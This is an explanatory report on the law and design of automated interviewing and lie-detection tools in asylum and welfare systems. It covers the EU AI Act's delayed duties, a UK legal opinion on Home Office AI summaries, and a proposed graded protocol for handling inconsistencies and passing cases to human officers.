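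The United States has no general right to a human decision. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, provide human oversight and let affected people appeal where appropriate. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights. However, agencies can grant themselves waivers, and applicants cannot sue to enforce the memorandum. Some programmes and places have stronger rules. For example, SNAP requires public employees to conduct interviews, and Michigan bans fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies.

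### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act lists polygraphs "or similar tools" used by migration and border authorities as high-risk systems. The list also covers AI that helps these authorities examine asylum, visa or residence applications, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to decide whether to cut or reclaim them.

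High-risk systems remain legal. Their makers must manage risks, keep logs, declare each system's accuracy and design it so that a human can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Authorities must tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. A person adversely affected by a decision can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role in it. That would be a considerable improvement for individual travellers after the iBorderCtrl litigation, which left the project's results secret.

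Some tools may avoid these duties because the Act exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A developer could argue that summarising an interview is merely preparatory. But as the earlier Afghan example suggests, a summary that omits one explanation can materially influence the outcome. No known court ruling has decided the point.

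Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data, but only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so it probably covers many lie detectors. An EU university that used such software on applicants' video interviews would run a serious legal risk, while a border guard could use similar software under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. This distinction is hard to defend on scientific grounds, because the software is no more accurate at a border than in a classroom. The Act does not apply to British universities when they interview applicants from outside the EU for courses in Britain.

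The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed them. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026; Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). These uses include migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The later date of 2 August 2028 does not apply here because it is for AI built into regulated products.

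The individual right to an explanation will probably be delayed as well, because it applies only to systems classed as high-risk. Under the Act as originally adopted, public authorities have until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, and the deadline for the EU's large migration databases is the end of that year. An agency that installed a credibility tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years before the main duties applied, unless it changed the design significantly. The GDPR and the asylum rules apply in the meantime.

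### The legal opinion on the Home Office tools

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a challenge to the Home Office's asylum tools has to rely on general law. In February 2026 the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson completed a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. They worked from public information, before the Home Office gave the summarisation tool to all caseworkers.

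The barristers do not argue that AI has no place in asylum decisions. Letting it determine claims would breach the ban on returning people to torture in the European Convention on Human Rights, because that ban requires a rigorous and independent assessment. Using it as an aid need not be a breach if safeguards are adequate and a human decides. The opinion finds the present safeguards wanting on several grounds:

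- **Inquiry.** Before adopting the tools, the Home Office had a duty to measure how often they were wrong, whether they affected decisions and whether they were biased.
- **Relevant evidence.** A caseworker who relies on a summary that omits something important may fail to consider evidence that the law requires her to consider.
- **Fairness.** Applicants have a right to know that AI is involved and how, and to see what it produced. Failing to tell them is "likely to be unlawful".
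- **Data protection.** Inaccurate summaries, and denying applicants the chance to see and correct them, would breach the British version of the GDPR.

In reply to an information request, the Home Office said it would not tell applicants, because caseworkers still have to review the full transcript. The barristers accept that the objection about relevant evidence largely fails if caseworkers do this review properly.

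The fairness argument depends less on how carefully caseworkers read. The applicant is best placed to notice that a summary has left out the reason for a changed date, and showing them the summary would take little effort. The Home Office could object that applicants already have the transcript, and that the law does not normally entitle people to see an official's working notes. But unlike notes a caseworker makes from her own reading, an AI summary may shape what she looks for. No court is known to have ruled on this.

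In the meantime, data protection law offers applicants a practical way to seek the AI summaries of their interviews. Anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and these summaries plainly contain such data. The Home Office could refuse under an exemption for immigration control, but only if disclosure would be likely to harm that control, and the barristers could not foresee how it would. However, applicants who do not know the summary exists are unlikely to ask for it.

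The barristers also assess the tools against the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments. They doubt that it binds the Home Office directly, though a court might use it to judge what is reasonable. Open Rights Group reported in a June 2026 briefing that the Home Office had confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles and had referred to the pilots in its explanation. The barristers suggest instead using an index that directs caseworkers to the relevant paragraphs of the transcript without rewriting them, which would avoid much of the argument.

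### The developers' own rules

Companies that supply AI models also restrict what customers may do with them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including migration and essential government services, without human review. Google's policy on generative AI has a similar rule for automated decisions that harm people's rights, such as those about social welfare. Microsoft's code of conduct requires appropriate human oversight where a decision could affect someone's legal position or human rights. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed.

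These rules apply to some of the systems described earlier. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office tools run GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, and Michigan's error checker for SNAP runs on a Google platform. Both governments state that employees make the decisions, which appears to satisfy the policies. None of the three rules sets a minimum time for human review or requires the reviewer to see the original evidence, so a caseworker who approved a flag in ten seconds might comply.

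Enforcement is the larger weakness. A developer may not be able to see how a government uses its model, and has a commercial reason not to investigate a large customer closely. An applicant harmed by a breach has no contract with the developer and would normally have to bring any claim against the agency under ordinary law.

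## How an interviewer should handle an inconsistency and when a person should take over

Asylum applicants and benefit recipients often have a legal right to answer a suspicion before it counts against them, but most of the systems covered so far give them little opportunity to do so. The table compares what happens after something looks wrong. DIAS, the German dialect program in the table, has covered several Arabic dialects since 2017 and Dari, Farsi and Pashto since 2022, according to EuroMeSCo (2025), a network of research institutes.

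| System | What triggers suspicion | Is the applicant told? | Can the applicant correct the answer? | Who sees the flag | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVATAR kiosk at Nogales | A change in the voice | Only if an officer asks about it | Not at the kiosk, but with the officer afterwards | Border officer | The usual interview (flags played no part in decisions) |
| iBorderCtrl | Face and head movements | Not normally | No | Border guard | Suggested further checks |
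| Voice analysis on British benefit calls | Software alerts and the caller's "behaviours" | Not during the first call | In a second call, if the council arranges one | Call operator | Requests for documents, a visit or a second call, then possibly a fraud investigation |
| CAS Shield student interviews | Doubts about the recording (the software's part is unclear) | Not necessarily | In a second recording, if the university offers one | University staff | A second recording or rejection |
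| Home Office asylum summaries | A conflict that the caseworker notices | Not about the summary | In the transcript, but not in the summary | Caseworker (the tool itself produces no flags) | The caseworker may count the conflict against the applicant |
| German dialect recognition | Speech that points to a different origin | Unclear | Unclear | Asylum official | An indication of origin for the official to weigh |
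| MiDAS in Michigan | A mismatch with wage records, or no reply | By a questionnaire that left out the facts | In the questionnaire or on appeal | Often nobody before the finding | A fraud finding, a penalty and collection |
| Kentucky's virtual agent | An incomplete report or a reported change | The caller reports the change | With a worker | Benefits worker | The worker deals with the report |

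None of these systems shows applicants which facts conflict and asks them why. MiDAS came closest, but its questionnaire did not set out the conflict. AVATAR, iBorderCtrl and the British voice software could not, because they analysed behaviour and did not compare facts. An automated interviewer should therefore not use behavioural signals, and the steps proposed below apply only to mismatches in content.

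### Standards written for human interviewers

Guidance for human interviewers covers most of what an automated interviewer would need. The broadest standard is the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021), known as the Méndez Principles. They deal mainly with police interviews of suspects but also cover "administrative authorities". They reject lie detection technology as inaccurate.

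None of this guidance was written for automated interviewers. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Shifting Mindsets, Transforming Practice* (2026), a guide to implementing the Principles, leaves out artificial intelligence because the topic merits its own analysis. *Practical guides and tools*, a list from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), includes a 2025 guide to recording interviews, but the agency's core guide to conducting them dates from 2014. Still, most of the rules are based on how people remember events and react to pressure, which should matter just as much when a machine asks the questions.

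### A graded response to a mismatch

An interviewer should first let applicants give their account in their own words, without interruption, and only then ask about gaps and discrepancies, as the Méndez Principles recommend. A program that interrupted at the first conflicting date might cut off the applicant's explanation for it.

When the program finds a mismatch, it should first check that it heard and translated the answer correctly. This takes a few seconds and can be done without accusing anyone. If a speech recogniser gets 2% of dates wrong and the errors are independent, 18% of interviews with ten dates will contain at least one wrong date. If reading each date back catches nine errors in ten, that share falls to 2%.

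The program should read back every important answer, not just the doubtful ones, or applicants will learn that a read-back means trouble. It should also show the answer on a screen or let the caller use the keypad, because a spoken "no, that's wrong" can be misheard too. When an interview is translated, applicants who hear their answers repeated in their own language cannot tell whether the English version is right, so the program should keep the audio and have a second interpreter listen to any passage that matters.

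If the mismatch remains, the program should ask about the subject once more, in neutral words. "Please tell me about your last days in that job" is better than "Are you sure you left in May?", which suggests that May was wrong. People often change their answer when they hear the same question twice, so the program should explain that it is checking its understanding. Accusing the applicant would be worse. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014), in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods*, found that accusatory questioning produced more true confessions than direct questioning but also more false ones. They urged caution because few studies were available. An immigration interview also differs from a police interrogation, but an applicant who depends on the interviewer's goodwill may likewise agree to something untrue.

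The third step is to point out the inconsistency and invite the applicant to explain it. UNHCR's *Credibility Assessment Checklists*, which the UN refugee agency produced for asylum systems in the EU, tell officials to put all apparent inconsistencies to the applicant and to offer another interview if necessary. EUAA's *Practical Guide on Evidence and Risk Assessment* (2024) adds that officials should look for the cause of an inconsistency, since the cause determines how much it matters. The program should state both versions and their sources: "Your form gives March, and today you said May. Can you tell me why they differ?" It should accept "I don't know" and should not list possible explanations, because an anxious applicant may pick whichever sounds safest.

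The UNHCR advice is hard to follow literally because software can find far more mismatches than an official would. Every refugee in the memory study by Herlihy and colleagues changed some details, and asking an applicant to account for each change would amount to an interrogation. The EUAA guide cautions that dwelling on peripheral facts can mislead applicants about what they need to explain. A workable compromise is for the program to ask only about mismatches that could affect the decision, and for the agency to disregard any mismatch the applicant was not asked about.

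Fourth, the program should record both versions and the explanation rather than replace the old answer with the new one, since a caseworker may need to know that the applicant corrected a date within a minute and without prompting. The record should include the exact question, the original words, the translation and a link to the audio. Applicants should then be able to review it. The Méndez Principles require interviewers to go over the information with the interviewee and note any amendments. They also caution that poorly worded summaries can distort an account, so the program should show applicants their own words rather than a paraphrase. UNHCR wants applicants to be able to explain inconsistencies until the decision is made, so they also need a way to add something after the interview.

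Finally, the program should pass on the facts without a verdict. A useful note might read: "Form: left job in March. Interview: left job in May. Applicant's explanation: the form asked about her main job, and she kept a weekend job until May. Not yet checked." A caseworker can check this by rereading the form and phoning the weekend employer. A label such as "deceptive, 72%" gives her nothing to check and makes automation bias more likely. It also implies that the applicant intended to mislead, which the program has no evidence about.

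Leaving out the score could discard useful information, as some officials would argue, if an agency had measured how often a certain kind of mismatch turned out to be a lie among similar applicants. None of the agencies discussed here has published such a measurement.

### Whether the program may hide what it has noticed

Disclosing evidence early helps liars adapt their stories, but it can also distort an honest account. According to the Méndez Principles, what people say after seeing the evidence may reflect what they have just learned, or what they think they should say, rather than what they remember. If an applicant remembers entering in July but the program tells them that a border record shows June, they may change their answer to June even if the record is wrong.

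Experiments on mock suspects support waiting to reveal evidence. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, pooled such experiments and found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than at the start. They advised considerable caution about the size of some effects, because there were signs that small studies had inflated them. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025) adds that overwhelming people with evidence early on often leads to unreliable statements. Because real interviews are less predictable than laboratory ones, it also recommends that training focus on adapting these methods to the interview, which a fixed script can do only to a limited extent.

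Waiting to disclose evidence can also help the interviewer test it. Madfors and Oleszkiewicz suggest that interviewers disclose evidence in a way that helps establish whether it is reliable. For example, if, before hearing what the database contains, a woman says that her cousin with the same name once used her address, the agency has a reason to doubt the database. The same remark would be less convincing after she had heard about the conflicting entry.

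These arguments justify delaying disclosure, but not withholding it permanently. They are weaker when an answer conflicts with the applicant's own form, because the applicant already knows what the form contains or can reasonably ask to see it. When an answer conflicts with an outside record, a delay is useful mainly for facts that honest people rarely forget, which rules out most exact dates.

Waiting to raise an inconsistency is also different from deceiving the applicant about it. The Méndez Principles accept carefully timed disclosure but forbid lies, misrepresentations and partial truths. An automated interviewer should therefore say at the start that it compares answers with the form and with official records, and that it will ask about any differences before the end. If an applicant asks halfway through whether there is a problem, the program may say that it has a few points to go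 over later, but not that everything is fine.

The sceptical avatar planned for iBorderCtrl would have had the drawbacks of both approaches, because it would have shown travellers that they were under suspicion without telling them what they needed to explain.

### How sure an agency must be before it acts

Whether a flag is good enough depends on what the agency wants to do with it. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a real falsehood, and *C* the harm of acting on a truthful person. The expected benefit of acting is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is worthwhile when the first exceeds the second:

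*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The ratios in the next table are illustrations, not measurements. The last column applies them to a flag with a 13.7% chance of being right, the figure calculated for iBorderCtrl when 5% of travellers lie:

| Action | Assumed ratio | Threshold | Is 13.7% enough? |
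|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a short question | *B* is ten times *C* | 9% | Yes |
| Demand further documents | *B* is four times *C* | 20% | No |
| Suspend a payment | *B* equals *C* | 50% | No |
| Refuse the application | *C* is ten times *B* | 91% | No |

If a flag is correct 13.7% of the time, acting on it is justified only if the benefit of acting on a correct flag is at least 6.3 times the harm of acting on a wrong one. In the earlier food assistance example, 2.5% of flagged cases involved fraud, so treating a flag as a sign of fraud would be worthwhile only if the benefit were at least 39 times the harm.

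Agencies and applicants will disagree about *B* and *C*. A border agency may put a high value on stopping one smuggler, and a refugee facing return to a prison may think a wrong refusal does far more than ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but an agency that uses it has to state its assumptions. To justify refusing people on a 13.7% flag, an official has to argue that a correct refusal does more than six times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

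A question can even help a truthful person by letting them correct a mistake before it does damage. In that case *C* is close to zero or negative, and the program should ask about a material mismatch however unlikely a lie is. This applies only if the question is polite and short, and even then twenty of them would harm a traumatised applicant.

The answer then changes *p*. Suppose that after a 13.7% flag, 80% of truthful people can give an explanation that checks out, but only 20% of liars can. If an applicant cannot give one, the chance that the flag was right rises to:

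(0.137 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.137 × 0.8) + (0.863 × 0.2)] = 39%

That is enough to ask for documents but far from enough to refuse. Each stage can do more harm than the last, so the agency needs more evidence each time. Even a flag above 91% would not justify an automatic refusal. Applicants usually have a legal right to reply and to have their own evidence considered, and a rule that knowingly refused nine honest people in every hundred would be hard to defend to those people.

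### When a person should take over at once

Some situations call for a human officer whatever the score and whatever the stage of the interview:

- The applicant asks for a person. The program should not demand a reason or treat the request as suspicious.
- The applicant is distressed, ill or exhausted. The Méndez Principles tell interviewers to delay in such cases, because continuing can retraumatise people and produce poor information.
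- The applicant is a child, or may be one. Children need support that a script cannot provide, and an official should not rely on software to settle a disputed age.
- The applicant mentions torture, trafficking or sexual violence. The EUAA guide notes that such experiences can create a need for special procedural support, including more time and expert opinions.
- The program repeatedly fails to understand the applicant. Two failures on one question would be a reasonable limit.
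- An answer would disqualify the applicant. A person should confirm it before it has any effect, since it may be a misheard word or a misunderstood question.
- The next question would be about possible fraud.

Distress is the hardest of these to detect. Using the same kind of voice or face analysis that failed to detect lies would be a mistake. The program can respond to what people say, to long silences and to the press of a button that stays visible throughout, but it will miss people who suffer quietly. Staff could listen to a sample of recordings to find out how often this happens. Agencies that expect many traumatised applicants should offer a human interviewer from the start.

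The fraud trigger needs a clear boundary, because almost any mismatch could in theory involve fraud. A program can ask which of two dates is correct and why they differ. It should stop before asking whether the applicant meant to deceive, a question the MiDAS questionnaire included. The Principles similarly require police to halt an interview if a witness becomes a suspect, explain the change and inform the person of their rights. An applicant suspected of fraud also needs to know that the purpose of the conversation has changed and that a lawyer or adviser may help.

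If nobody is available, the program should save the interview, book an appointment and stop any deadline from running. It should also record a neutral reason for the transfer, such as "caller asked for a person", because an officer could read "interview terminated" as an attempt to avoid questions.

### One wrong date in two designs

Suppose a warehouse worker claims unemployment benefit by phone and truthfully says that his last shift was on 13 May. His employer's record shows 31 May, because the payroll system uses the last day of the month as the leaving date for everyone. His claim starts on 14 May, so he appears to have claimed for more than two weeks while still employed.

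In a poor design, the program finds the mismatch during the call but moves on to the next question. It marks the case "high risk: undeclared work" and sends him a form asking whether he knowingly gave false information. The form does not mention the employer's date, so he assumes it is routine and ticks "no". A caseworker with 60 cases to clear sees the risk label, the employer's record and a denial with no explanation. She stops his payments and records fraud. The man first learns about 31 May from the decision letter, and by the time he appeals, he has missed a month's rent.

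A better program reads back "13 May" and he confirms it. Because the conflicting date comes from an outside record, the program asks him to describe his last week at work before it mentions the record. He says his last shift was a Wednesday and he handed in his badge the next morning. The program then tells him that his employer's record gives 31 May and asks whether he knows why the dates differ. He does not know, but he offers to send his final payslip and a message from his supervisor about the badge.

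The note to the caseworker contains both dates, his description, his answer and the offer of documents, but no risk score. She phones the employer, finds out how the payroll system works and approves the claim in the same week. She also learns that everyone who has left that warehouse will have the wrong date, so the agency can correct the other files before accusing anyone.

The better design would also work if he were lying. If he had worked until 31 May, he would have committed to a detailed account before hearing about the record, and the payslip would have contradicted it. The caseworker would then have had evidence to put to him rather than just a flag.

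### Objections to handing cases to people

An officer who takes over a doubtful case can do things that the program cannot, such as telephoning an employer, finding an interpreter who speaks the right dialect or noticing that a question made no sense. But people judge honesty badly too, perhaps only slightly better than chance, so escalation would be pointless if the officer merely watched the applicant's face and formed an impression. The EUAA guide tells officials to leave no room for "intuition or gut feelings". Escalation is worthwhile only if the officer has the time and authority to investigate, and a ten-minute second interview with no access to the file would add little.

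Referral also takes time and can create suspicion. If a guard calls a traveller aside, the traveller may miss a train, and the next official may assume the guard had a good reason. An agency can reduce this stigma by also referring some cases at random. If a program refers 10% of cases because of a mismatch and another 5% at random, a third of the people who reach an officer were chosen at random, and officers who know this have less reason to assume that a referred person lied. The agency could also use the random cases to measure how many false answers the program misses. But random referral makes some people with good applications wait, so it suits a benefits office, where a worker can make a short call, better than a crowded border post.

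The number of flags is a more serious problem. At Nogales, the kiosk flagged about five answers in a typical interview of 15 questions. If an officer spent three minutes on each flag, the review would take 15 minutes, compared with 20 for an ordinary interview. Overloaded officers are likely either to approve the flags without checking or to ignore them, and neither response protects anybody. Letting the program clear up misheard and misunderstood answers first would remove many of these referrals, though nobody has measured how many.

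Agencies can test whether officers are rubber-stamping flags. They could slip some files with a known innocent explanation for the mismatch into the normal workload and count how often officers find it. They could also require officers to cite evidence other than the flag for an adverse decision. An officer who cannot do so has probably relied on the flag alone.

If the officers still cannot keep up, the agency should raise the threshold for referral or hire more staff. It should not leave unexamined flags on the files for someone to rely on later, because a mismatch does not become stronger evidence with time, and the applicant will probably find it harder to explain.
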